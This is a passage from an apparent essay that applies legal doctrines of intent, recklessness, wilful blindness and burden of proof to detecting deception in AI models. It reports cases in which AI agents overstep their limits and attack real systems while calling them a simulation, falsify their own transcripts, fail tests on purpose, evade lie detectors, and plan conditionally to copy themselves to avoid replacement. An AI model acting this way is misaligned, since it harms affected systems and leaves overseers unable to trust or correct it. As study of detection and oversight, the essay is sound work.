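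*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, argues that researchers don't yet have the confidently labelled examples needed to evaluate such a detector for language models. A case counts as strategic deception only if the model believed one thing and was trying to make someone believe another. Both are hard to establish because a model's behaviour varies so much with context. A model told to lie may simply be following instructions, and one that lies in a dramatic scenario may be continuing a story. Smith and colleagues consider the workarounds proposed so far valuable but insufficient alone.

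One control can at least distinguish the instruction to lie from the lie itself. Suppose a developer tells a model to lie in 1,000 conversations, and it lies in 700 but not in the other 300. A probe that detects lying should fire only in the 700. If it fires in all 1,000, it is detecting the instruction. The developer can also run the opposite check, on lies that nobody asked for. Apollo's tests partly did this, since the probe was trained on instructions and then flagged a trader who concealed a trade without being told to. That result is evidence against the simplest version of the objection.

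Even after these checks, researchers can label a lie only when evidence outside the detector exposes it, such as a correct answer the model gave a moment earlier. Developers want the detector to catch lies that no other evidence exposes, and a model may represent those differently from the lies in the training set. Researchers can get a known answer without relying on a confession by planting a goal in a model, as Anthropic did in its auditing trial. But a goal trained in over a short period may not resemble one that a model acquires gradually while learning something else.

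For this reason, a probe's score should not be the only evidence for a verdict. The score is much stronger when it agrees with evidence that has a different weakness. For example, a paired test can show that an incentive changed a model's answer, but not whether the model was aware that its answer was false. A probe may indicate that awareness, though there is some doubt about exactly what it detects. If both point to a lie, an innocent explanation has to account for both results.

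### What full access settles

fMRI measures blood flow around hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time, whereas researchers can read every number inside a model. They still have to work out what those numbers mean.

The mental element has to coincide with the act, but a later brain scan cannot recover the person's state at that time. Semrau's scan in 2009 could not show what he had intended years earlier. But if a developer keeps a model's weights and the exact text of a run, it can feed the text through the model again and recover the activations almost exactly as they were when the model acted.

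However, the developer has to have kept everything. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that they had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was not available to its own researchers either. METR's long report never mentions activations. METR also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and feeding an altered transcript through the model would produce activations for a run that never took place.

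### What repeated runs settle

Anthropic had better access when it investigated its own models. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the exercises had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that everything was a simulation.

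If the model believed that, it did not knowingly attack anyone. Anthropic at first accepted the explanation but later retracted its acceptance, writing that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based "solely on what Claude said it believed". The investigators restarted the run from various points with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

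This pattern suggests recklessness rather than knowledge, because the model would risk harming real systems but would not attack a system it was certain was real. Reinhard Frank's test from German law, which asks whether the person would have acted if certain of the result, would count in the model's favour. The reruns show what the model would do given various beliefs, but they don't establish which belief it had during the original run. A model that sincerely thought it was in a simulation might also have been willing to continue if it had been less sure.

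A second experiment gives indirect evidence about that belief. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, separate copies of the model looked at individual pieces of evidence from the incident and took 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had taken only 1 per cent of them that way. The copies saw each piece without the preceding context, so their answers are a fair measure of what an uninvolved observer would have concluded, which is the question for negligence. The answers are also good evidence that the model's reading was biased, but treating them as proof of what it believed would repeat the error of *DPP v Smith*. Anthropic also examined the model's activations, which only "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state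 or more confident than it was.

Repetition can also show that a single run was lucky. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model identified its target as real and stopped at once. When the investigators reran parts of that transcript, the model continued its attack in most of the reruns. A court judging the original run would credit the model with stopping, but a developer deciding whether to release it should give more weight to the reruns, because users will start many runs.

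### What changing the state settles

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to alter a plan inside a model to see whether its output would change, which is close to a test that nobody can run on a defendant: changing a single belief to see whether conduct changes. They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and their tool indicated that Claude was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". They edited the tool's description to refer to a mouse instead, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. The rhyme changed accordingly in about half the attempts. As in other steering experiments, the successes are stronger evidence than the failures, because the plan may lie partly elsewhere in the network.

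*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses a main example that matters more for safety. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed representations connected with recognising a test, then repeated some of their behavioural tests. The model misbehaved more often in some of them, so its good conduct had depended partly on those representations. Suppressing them partly removes the doubt about results from a model that may have noticed it was being tested.

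If suppressing a model's representation of being tested changes its behavior, that does not completely establish that awareness of the test was the cause. A representation found by comparing tests with ordinary conversations may also encode caution or a sense that something is artificial, and suppressing it would then change more than one state. Researchers can suppress unrelated representations of similar strength to see whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. They can also check whether the altered model still answers ordinary questions about ethics and consequences as before. If the model does, awareness of the test becomes a more likely explanation for the change, though the name given to the representation still depends on the examples researchers used to find it.

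## Setting the standard of proof when the evidence is often wrong

Even when a paired test and a probe both indicate a lie, someone has to decide whether the evidence is enough to prove it. Courts often leave such decisions to jurors. In experiments, ordinary people often misjudge other people's mental states, sometimes even when the experimenter has told them what the person was thinking.

### How well people sort mental states

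Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, wrote 150 three-sentence stories about a man called John who causes harm. In one, he drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each of the thirty plots had five versions that differed only in the middle sentence, which gave John's state of mind, such as awareness of a substantial risk that cyclists would be hurt. In the sorting experiment, 201 American adults each read one version of every plot, with definitions based on the Model Penal Code beside it, and chose the definition that fitted John best. Guessing would have given 20 per cent accuracy. Nine professors of criminal law, who sorted all the stories as a check, were right 84 per cent of the time.

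Real jurors have to infer the mental state from circumstances. In *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), Ginther, Shen and colleagues tested this with nine offences that depend on awareness of a fact, such as whether a bag contains drugs. In the clearest version of the smuggling story, John opens the bag and looks inside. In another, his uncle pays him to carry it across the border and says with a wink that "it's just coffee".

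| John's state of mind | Correct when the story stated it (2011) | Best answer chosen when readers had to infer it (2018) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | 78% | Not tested |
| Knowledge | 50% | 81% |
| Recklessness | 40% | 40% |
| Negligence | 48% | 53% |
| No fault | 88% | 74% |

The two 40 per cent figures mean different things. In the 2018 study, the researchers thought recklessness was the best answer to the story with the wink, but accepted that a reader could reasonably choose knowledge or negligence. In the 2011 study, the story stated that John was aware of a risk, so a wrong answer was a failure to apply the definition. A developer could have this second problem even with a perfect detector, if reviewers misclassified its readings.

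Confusing knowledge with recklessness can greatly change a defendant's sentence. Jones and colleagues note that in Colorado a knowing killing carries sixteen to forty-eight years in prison, while a reckless one may carry no prison time.

Better wording helps somewhat. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) tested new definitions and new stories on 1,613 people. Changing "realizes it is very likely" to "realizes there is some risk" raised the share who recognised recklessness from 42 to 70 per cent. Across all the reworded stories, 59 per cent recognised it, and about 70 per cent of the remaining errors mistook recklessness for knowledge. The new wording worked largely by making the risk sound smaller, so it helps little when the risk really was high.

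The rewording did not change how severely people wanted to punish John. With the new definitions, their average punishment rating on a scale from 0 to 9 was 4.9 for knowing harm and 4.8 for reckless harm. Apparently many people can see the difference between the two states but don't think it matters much morally.

This attitude can override the legal rule. In the 2018 experiments, 82 per cent of readers convicted John when he had acted recklessly and the statute mentioned no mental element. When the statute expressly required knowledge, 81 per cent still convicted him. Ginther and colleagues then asked readers to also name his state of mind. Of those who had learned that a conviction required knowledge, 33 per cent said he knew, compared with 18 per cent of those who had not. Some readers may have decided he deserved conviction and chosen the finding to match. They decided alone, and nobody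 had told them how sure they had to be, so a properly instructed jury might do better.

A reviewer who thinks an agent behaved disgracefully may do the same. The developer can make this harder by asking reviewers what the agent was aware of without telling them which state the rule requires.

### Bad outcomes and bad reputations

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. An adviser tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and approves the programme, which does the predicted harm. Of the people who heard this story, 82 per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. Other people heard the same story with a programme that would help the environment, and only 23 per cent of them said he helped it intentionally.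 This difference is called the side-effect effect, or Knobe effect.

Professional training does not remove this effect. In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde gave both stories to 36 French judges. Of these, 86 per cent judged the harm intentional, while 11 per cent judged the help intentional. Whether this is a mistake is disputed, since some philosophers think the ordinary idea of doing something intentionally includes a moral judgement. A judge who holds the chairman responsible for a harm he foresaw as certain is also close to the English law of oblique intent.

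A finding of intent is harder to defend when it depends on how bad the harm was. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde told 32 other judges about a mayor who builds a road without caring what it does to the environment. Some read that the construction temporarily disturbed animals, and others that it killed them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average agreement that the mayor had harmed the environment intentionally was 3.33 in the mild version and 5.18 in the severe one.

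Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, suspected that some readers of the mild version saw no harm in it. They repeated the experiment in Germany with 80 law students, whose average ratings were 4.20 for the mild version and 4.95 for the severe one. Excluding five students who said that nothing had been harmed raised the mild average to 4.50, leaving a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among 80 people without legal training, the averages were 4.48 and 6.00, and the gap remained after the same exclusion. Severity therefore seems to influence lay people more reliably than law students, though the groups were small.

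An actor's character may affect judgments of mental state more than the severity of the outcome does. In *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, Strohmaier and Kneer ran five experiments in which 1,446 participants judged company directors for a harmful side effect. Both lay people and legal professionals attributed more intent, knowledge and recklessness to directors with bad characters. The severity of the outcome had only limited and inconsistent effects.

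A developer should therefore not tell reviewers how much damage an answer did or anything about the model's reputation. Both facts are relevant to the decision, but at other steps. Damage affects how serious it would be to miss a lie, and a record of lying affects how probable a lie was before anyone examined the answer. A reviewer who also lets either fact influence how they interpret the evidence counts it twice.

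Developers increasingly use language models as reviewers, and these have biases of their own. Guilherme Almeida and colleagues ran eight experiments on moral and legal judgement with four models, including GPT-4, and reported in 2024 that the models tended to exaggerate effects found in people. In a 2025 study, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that American federal judges had earlier decided. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant influenced the judges but not the model, which followed precedent. The appeal did not depend on judging anyone's intent, however, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old. A developer can run the same kind of check on a current reviewer by showing it the same transcript with a mild ending and a disastrous one, and seeing whether it changes its finding about what the model under review believed.

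### Deriving the standard from the costs of error

Suppose that, on all the evidence, the probability that a model lied is p. Let C1 be the cost of a false finding and C2 the cost of missing a real lie. Acting on the finding is a mistake only if the model was honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the model lied, so its expected cost is p × C2. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which rearranges to:

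p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Courts apply roughly this standard, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities, to most civil claims. It suits a dispute over money, where wrongly making one side pay is about as bad as wrongly leaving the other uncompensated. If a false finding is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and many writers connect that ratio with proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for criminal convictions. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in a separate opinion that the choice of standard depends on the relative social costs of the two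 kinds of error.

Courts avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt. English judges tell jurors that they must be sure of the defendant's guilt. Laurence Tribe, an American constitutional lawyer, objected in 1971 that a legal system that set a number would announce in advance how many innocent people it was prepared to convict. This objection has little force for an AI developer, which should announce the error rate it accepts so that others can criticise it.

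Another objection comes from an example by the legal scholar Charles Nesson. Twenty-five prisoners are in a yard when twenty-four of them kill a guard. The last one takes no part, and nobody can tell which one he was. Each prisoner has a 0.96 probability of being guilty, yet hardly anyone would convict a prisoner on that figure alone, because it contains nothing about what he did. If twenty-four of twenty-five software agents had attacked a server, their developer could reasonably shut down all twenty-five, even though this would leave the innocent agent's work unfinished. But that probability would be a poor basis for recording that a particular agent had attacked if someone later meant to study that agent's motives.

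A breach also has several elements, and courts normally ask whether each one meets the standard. Under a rule against lying, a tester might be 95 per cent sure of each of three elements: that a statement was false, that the model believed it to be false, and that the user expected the truth. If the elements are independent, the probability that all three are present is 0.95³, or about 0.86. Each element then passes a threshold of 0.91, but the breach as a whole doesn't. Since the formula weighs the harm of being wrong about the breach, a developer should apply the threshold to the breach as a whole.

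### When the thing looked for is rare

The probability that a flagged case is real depends on both the detector's accuracy and the base rate, which is how common the state is among all the cases examined. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report by a committee of the US National Academies, describes a hypothetical screening of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes a polygraph slightly more accurate than those in the typical study.

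| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| To accuse few loyal employees | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

The first setting would require an agency to investigate about 200 people for each spy it caught. Under the second, eight of the ten spies would pass, and the agency might trust them more as a result. The problem is that even a small percentage of the 9,990 loyal employees is a large number compared with ten spies.

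A much better detector has the same problem. Suppose that a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. (Apollo's probe did about as well in its own tests.) The detector flags 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so only 8.7 per cent of the flagged answers are deceptive. If the developer cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and the detector still catches 95 deceptive answers, it flags about 100 honest ones, and about 49 per cent of the flags are right, which is still slightly below the civil standard.

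Under the cost formula, a probability of 8.7 per cent justifies an action only if a miss is at least ten and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That probability may well be enough to justify asking a person to read the flagged answer, but it is not enough to justify recording the answer as a lie.

The same flag is much stronger evidence during an investigation. Suppose a developer has reason to think that a fifth of the answers from one run are deceptive, and examines 1,000 answers from that run. The original detector flags 190 of the 200 deceptive answers and 8 of the 800 honest ones, so 96 per cent of its flags are right. This is one reason a detector can be useful for questioning a suspect but nearly useless for screening a workforce.

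Nobody knows the base rate of deception for a deployed model, partly because researchers have few reliably labeled lies. A developer who reports how likely a flag is to be correct should therefore give that probability for several base rates, such as one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

### Combining evidence

A second detector can greatly raise the probability that a flagged answer is deceptive. Suppose, in the invented example, that it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It flags about 90 of the 95 deceptive answers that the first detector caught, but only 1 per cent, or about 10, of the 999 honest answers that the first detector wrongly flagged. About 90 per cent of the answers that both detectors flag are therefore deceptive, just short of the 91 per cent that a ratio of 10 to 1 requires. But if both detectors must flag an answer, the developer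 misses about ten deceptive answers out of 100 instead of five.

The calculation is shorter with odds and gives the same result. The odds of deception start at 1 to 999. A flag is 95 times as likely for a deceptive answer as for an honest one (0.95 ÷ 0.01), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 95. After two flags, the odds are 9,025 to 999, or about 9 to 1.

The multiplication is valid only if the detectors err independently. Suppose both are probes trained on instructions to play a dishonest character, and both go off whenever the model writes fiction. If the second probe flags exactly the same answers as the first, the probability stays at 8.7 per cent. If it repeats only half of the first probe's false alarms, about 500 honest answers carry two flags, and the probability rises to just 15 per cent. Testing the probes separately would not reveal the problem, because the second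 probe has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in both cases.

An English court heard this mistake in 1999, at the trial of Sally Clark, a solicitor accused of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million, which he got by squaring an estimate of one in 8,543 for a single death. Brothers share genes and a home, so a second death is more likely after a first than squaring assumes. The figure also ignored the base rate of the alternative, because mothers very rarely murder two babies. The jury convicted her. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results, but it also criticised the statistic.

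A developer can measure the dependence between two detectors' errors by running both on answers known to be honest. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and their errors are independent, both would flag about 10 of the same answers in 100,000. A count of 300 would show that they tend to raise false alarms on the same answers. A paired test and a probe are more likely to pass this check than two probes, but they can still err together if the wording that creates the incentive also sets off the probe.

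### Three decisions and who bears the burden

The right threshold depends on what the developer will do with the finding. Suppose an accounting assistant tells a customer that an unpaid invoice has been paid, and a reviewer must either excuse the answer as an honest mistake or record it as a lie. The customer needs a correction either way. If the record only feeds a monthly count of lies, excusing a lie distorts the count about as much as recording an honest mistake as a lie, so a threshold of 0.5 is reasonable.

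Retraining the model to stop it lying calls for more caution. A false finding of lying wastes money and may make the model's honest answers vaguer. Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it, as happened with OpenAI's cheating model. If a developer considers needless retraining three times as bad as a delay in necessary retraining, the threshold for retraining is a 0.75 probability that the model is lying.

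But the developer can retrain the model without proving that any particular answer was a lie, because the question is whether and how often the model lies. If all 100,000 answers in the invented example had been honest, the detector would have raised about 1,000 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 31. It raised 1,094, which is three standard deviations more. This excess is fair evidence that the model sometimes lies, although each flag is probably wrong. The inference is fragile because it depends on the exact false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, an entirely honest model would produce about 1,100 flags.

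In a release decision, by contrast, missing a real defect is the worse error. Let C1 now be the loss from holding back a sound model and C2 the loss from releasing one that dangerously deceives its users. If C2 is 99 times C1, then under the formula the developer should hold the model back whenever the probability of the defect is above 1 per cent. In practice, the developer then bears the burden of proving that the model is sound.

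This would be unacceptable in a criminal trial, where the presumption of innocence protects a person against the power of the state. Holding a model back for another month of tests costs the company money and delays any benefits, but it does not convict anyone. Laws about dangerous products and workplaces often put the burden of proof on the company too. A drug company must show American regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer accused of failing to take reasonably practicable precautions must prove that it could not practicably have done more. In both cases, the party with the burden creates the risk and has the best access to the evidence, as an AI developer does. If prosecutors charged one of the developer's employees over the same model, the ordinary criminal burden of proof would apply.

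A rule that holds a model back for even a small chance of deception is hard to satisfy, because passing an audit is only moderately good evidence that a model is sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models have a hidden tendency to deceive. An audit finds the tendency in 80 of the 100 and wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of the 900 sound models. It therefore passes 20 deceptive models and 855 sound ones, so a model that passes still has a 2.3 per cent chance of being deceptive. A second, independent audit with the same error rates would reduce this to about 0.5 per cent, which is low enough for release. But if the deceptive models passed the first audit because they recognised it as a test, and they recognise the second one too, the chance stays above 2 per cent.

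## Rules for when the state is avoided or cannot be proved

If a rule punishes people only when they know about a crime, it gives them a reason to avoid knowing. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, imagines the chief executive of a car company who suspects that his managers are falsifying emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to raise the subject again. His suspicion was correct, but he did not know about the fraud, so lowering the standard of proof would not help a prosecutor show that he did. Sarch points out that if ignorance were always an excuse, people could profit from crimes by making sure they didn't find out about them.

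Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat someone as knowing a fact if he believed it was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. English judges developed the doctrine in the 1860s, and by 2011 nearly every American federal appeals court applied it to crimes that require knowledge.

### *Global-Tech* and the copied fryer

In the leading American case, SEB, a maker of household appliances, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, agreed to supply fryers to an American firm. It bought an SEB fryer made for a foreign market, which carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's product. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and reported that the fryer infringed none of those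 he had found. Pentalpha's president, John Sham, held many American patents and knew that products for foreign markets usually lack American patent markings.

SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing its American customers to infringe SEB's patent. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent when the sales began, but eight of the nine justices upheld the verdict against Pentalpha because a jury could find that it had blinded itself. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha had hired a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's product. Alito could think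 of no reason for withholding this except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. Alito rejected that test, which would have made recklessness enough for this wrong, because a known risk may be much smaller than a high probability and because a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant.

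### Knowledge or a substitute for knowledge

Alito gave two reasons for treating the wilfully blind as if they knew. The traditional one is that they are just as culpable. The other is that people who know enough to shield themselves from proof in effect already know. These reasons are in tension, since the first treats wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge and the second treats it as a kind of knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes the decision as the first in which the Court let wilful blindness substitute for actual knowledge.

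Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, writing, "Willful blindness is not knowledge". A person can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it doesn't. Kennedy also doubted that willful blindness is always as bad as knowledge. A defence lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying to the court may be less culpable than one who knowingly presents the lie. Kennedy thought legislators should settle such questions, and judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He added that the doctrine was unnecessary in this case, because jurors could infer actual knowledge from the same facts.

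Sarch accepts wilful ignorance as a substitute for knowledge, but shows that defining it as knowledge misclassifies some cases. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. Suppose a courier thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that his suitcase contains drugs, and carefully avoids looking inside. He is wilfully ignorant, but the Code's definition does not cover him because 35 per cent is not a high probability. Another courier thinks the chance is 60 per cent but has no way to open the case. The definition may cover him, although he has not avoided finding out and is only reckless.

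Child (2021), in *Knowledge by any other name*, replies that equal blame can't turn one mental state into another. He also worries that requiring people to investigate whenever they reasonably can would turn much of what the law now calls recklessness into knowledge, because almost anyone who takes a risk could have stopped to check. He asks whether an arsonist who is unsure if a building is empty "knows" that someone is inside unless she has looked in every room.

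### Writing avoidance into a target

A developer can escape part of this dispute by writing the target to cover avoidance from the start, because Kennedy objected to judges widening a statute after the event. The developer also doesn't have to decide whether avoidance is as blameworthy as knowledge. It needs a rule against avoidance because, without one, the agent can have an incentive not to find out. If a payments agent loses reward for paying invoices that it knows are fraudulent, but loses nothing for paying invoices it hasn't checked, it does best by not checking.

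Under the target, avoiding a state should therefore count as having it. A clause could count an agent as knowing a fact if it thought the fact at least 30 per cent likely, could have checked with little effort, and chose not to. The 30 per cent threshold covers Sarch's first courier, the requirement that a check be available excludes his second, and the limit on effort resolves Child's question about the building. The developer's records should still distinguish knowledge from avoidance, because an agent that pays invoices it knows are fraudulent needs different retraining from one that avoids checking them.

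The choice not to check is the hardest of the three conditions to prove. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang found a way to reveal it in people. They offered participants a choice between $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each, and 74 per cent chose the equal split. In another version, participants did not know whether taking the $6 would hurt the stranger, and 44 per cent did not click a button that would have told them at no cost. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) cites this experiment as background on wilful ignorance and addresses a related question about AI models.

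A tester can look for the same pattern in the payments agent. Suppose the agent checks 95 per cent of ordinary invoices against a fraud register, but only 40 per cent of those with a suspicious change of bank details. General carelessness would not explain the difference. The tester can then promise the agent full credit for reporting a fraudulent invoice instead of paying it. If the agent now checks 95 per cent of the suspicious invoices too, it was probably avoiding an answer that would have stopped it from finishing the job.

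One part of a system can also keep another part ignorant. Sarch argues that a company should count as knowing a fact if its employees culpably kept their colleagues from learning it. In an AI system, a subordinate agent might find a fraud warning and leave it out of its report to the agent that makes payments. Similarly, *Law-Following AI* (2025) warns that an agent built to serve its user without regard for the law might hide its lawbreaking even from that user, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. A target should therefore also forbid an agent to withhold a warning from whoever is about to act on its report.

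Avoidance should not count as purpose, however. Sarch argues that no form of ignorance is enough by itself to treat someone as acting with purpose. An agent that skips a check may not want the fraud to succeed. In that case, a developer who recorded the agent as acting with purpose would search for a goal it doesn't have.

### Intentions with a condition attached

A rule about purpose also has a gap, because a defendant may say that he meant to cause harm only if something happened, and that it never did. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Holloway v. United States* (1999), two men stole cars by following drivers until they parked and then demanding the keys at gunpoint. The man with the gun testified that they planned to take the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". Federal law punished taking a car "with the intent to cause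 death or serious bodily harm". Holloway, the other man, argued that an intent to shoot only if necessary was not the intent the statute described.

Seven justices disagreed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a robber cannot cancel a forbidden intent by making his victim meet a condition the robber has no right to impose. The government must still prove that the defendant would at least have tried to kill or seriously harm the driver if that had been necessary to take the car, so a bluff is not enough. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that in ordinary English nobody "intends" a thing that depends on an event he hopes will not occur.

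Conditional plans are hard to detect when testing an AI agent because the condition may never arise in the tests. An agent might plan to copy itself to an outside server if it learns that the company is about to replace it, yet do nothing wrong in a thousand runs without such news. A target that forbids "intending to evade replacement" should therefore explicitly cover conditional plans. The prosecutors in Holloway had to rely on an accomplice's account of what he would have done, but a developer can supply the news to an isolated copy of the system and see what the agent does. The same method can distinguish a threat from a bluff. If an agent says it will delete a backup unless a manager approves its request, the tester can have a simulated manager refuse and see whether the agent deletes it.

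The drafter needs an exception for harmless conditional purposes. Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose counts unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. This exception covers an agent that plans to delete a customer's archive if the customer confirms the request, but not one that plans to delete it if nobody is watching.

### Keeping some evidence out of training

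Developers can also keep themselves from learning that a model lies. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training a model against a lie detector can remove the sign the detector reads without stopping the lying. If a developer has trained against its only lie detector, a later report that the detector finds no lies is weak evidence that the model is honest. A developer who thought lying highly probable, and trained against the detector to get a clean report, would come close to meeting both of Alito's requirements for willful blindness.

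The developer should therefore divide its detectors and tests into two groups before training begins, one for training the model and one reserved for evaluating it. The people who train the model should not see case-by-case results from the reserved group.

Holding a test back from training isn't enough if the developer also uses it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a reserved test misses 5 per cent of deceptive models, and the developer keeps producing new versions until one passes. If 20 versions are all deceptive and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The developer should record every use of a reserved test, count the failures as well as the pass, and replace the test after a fixed number of uses.

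### Objective standards for makers and users

Sometimes no available evidence can prove the state. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to detect when a language model is hiding knowledge, as in the weapons test that a model fails on purpose. The classifiers did better than human evaluators on small models. They did not reliably work on unfamiliar types of model or unfamiliar topics, and on every model above 70 billion parameters they did no better than guessing. The paper presents this as a limit of auditing without access to a model's internals, so tools that read those internals might do better. But until a developer has a method that works on its own model, it can't enforce a ban on deliberate failure by proving that a failure was deliberate.

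The law often responds to this difficulty by requiring proof of something else. Ayres and Balkin would do this for AI in general. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many legal rules impose liability only on someone who had a particular intention.
2. Present AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do.
3. A person who used an AI agent instead of a human one might therefore escape liability for the same harm.
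4. The law already deals with minds that it cannot read, and with companies that have no single mind, either by ascribing an intention to them or by comparing their conduct with an outside standard.
5. The best reasons for looking at a defendant's actual thoughts are to protect human liberty and to avoid frightening people out of lawful speech, and neither applies to a program.

They conclude that the law should hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards. The usual standard would be reasonable care, but strict liability or a stricter duty of care would apply wherever the law already imposes it on humans. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the court would treat the chatbot as a product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and warnings, rather than whether the chatbot acted with malice.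 A person who asks the chatbot for damaging claims and publishes them would still face the ordinary law of defamation, because people have intentions.

This approach is a persuasive way to decide who pays. It spares courts disputes about machine minds and removes the advantage of delegating to software. But a verdict then gives no information about why the system acted as it did. Ayres and Balkin would also have the law presume that AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, which is close to the presumption that Parliament abolished after *DPP v Smith*. The presumption does little harm when it only shifts a cost onto a company. If we used it in a target for AI, we would label a model that made a predictable mistake as having intended the result.

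The fifth step is also weaker for a developer than for a court, because penalties in training can make a model vague even without fear of being sued.

A more basic reply is that these standards govern people and do not specify which model a developer should build. A court might find that an honest model and a deceptive one caused the same harm despite the same precautions, but the developer has to choose between them. A reasonable developer would want to know which is which, so the duty of care may itself require examining internal states wherever the tools are good enough.

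*Law-Following AI* tries to fill this gap by placing legal duties on AI agents themselves, in addition to the liability of the people behind them, and by requiring developers to build agents that obey those duties. It argues that this matters most in government, where officials are often immune from lawsuits. One of the several ways it offers to handle mental elements is to treat an agent as knowing whatever someone put into its input during a task. This rule is easy to apply, because a tester only has to search the input, but it would count an agent as knowing a footnote on page 900 of a file even if the footnote had no effect on its answer.

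Another option is to drop the mental element and ask whether a reasonable person, with the same information and abilities as the agent, would have expected the harm. The article suggests marking such offences with an asterisk, as in "deceptive business practice*", to keep them separate from the human crimes. Developers could likewise give the substitute test its own name in their records, so that nobody later mistakes a count of careless statements for a count of lies.

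### The offence of failing to prevent fraud

The directing-mind rule continued to obstruct British prosecutions after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* case collapsed. In 2018 a judge dismissed fraud charges against Barclays over how it had raised money from Qatar during the 2008 financial crisis. Prosecutors alleged that senior executives, including the chief executive, had acted dishonestly. The judge held that even these executives were not the bank's directing mind for that transaction, because the board had not given them full authority over it. The High Court refused to revive the charges. All the executives who stood trial were acquitted.

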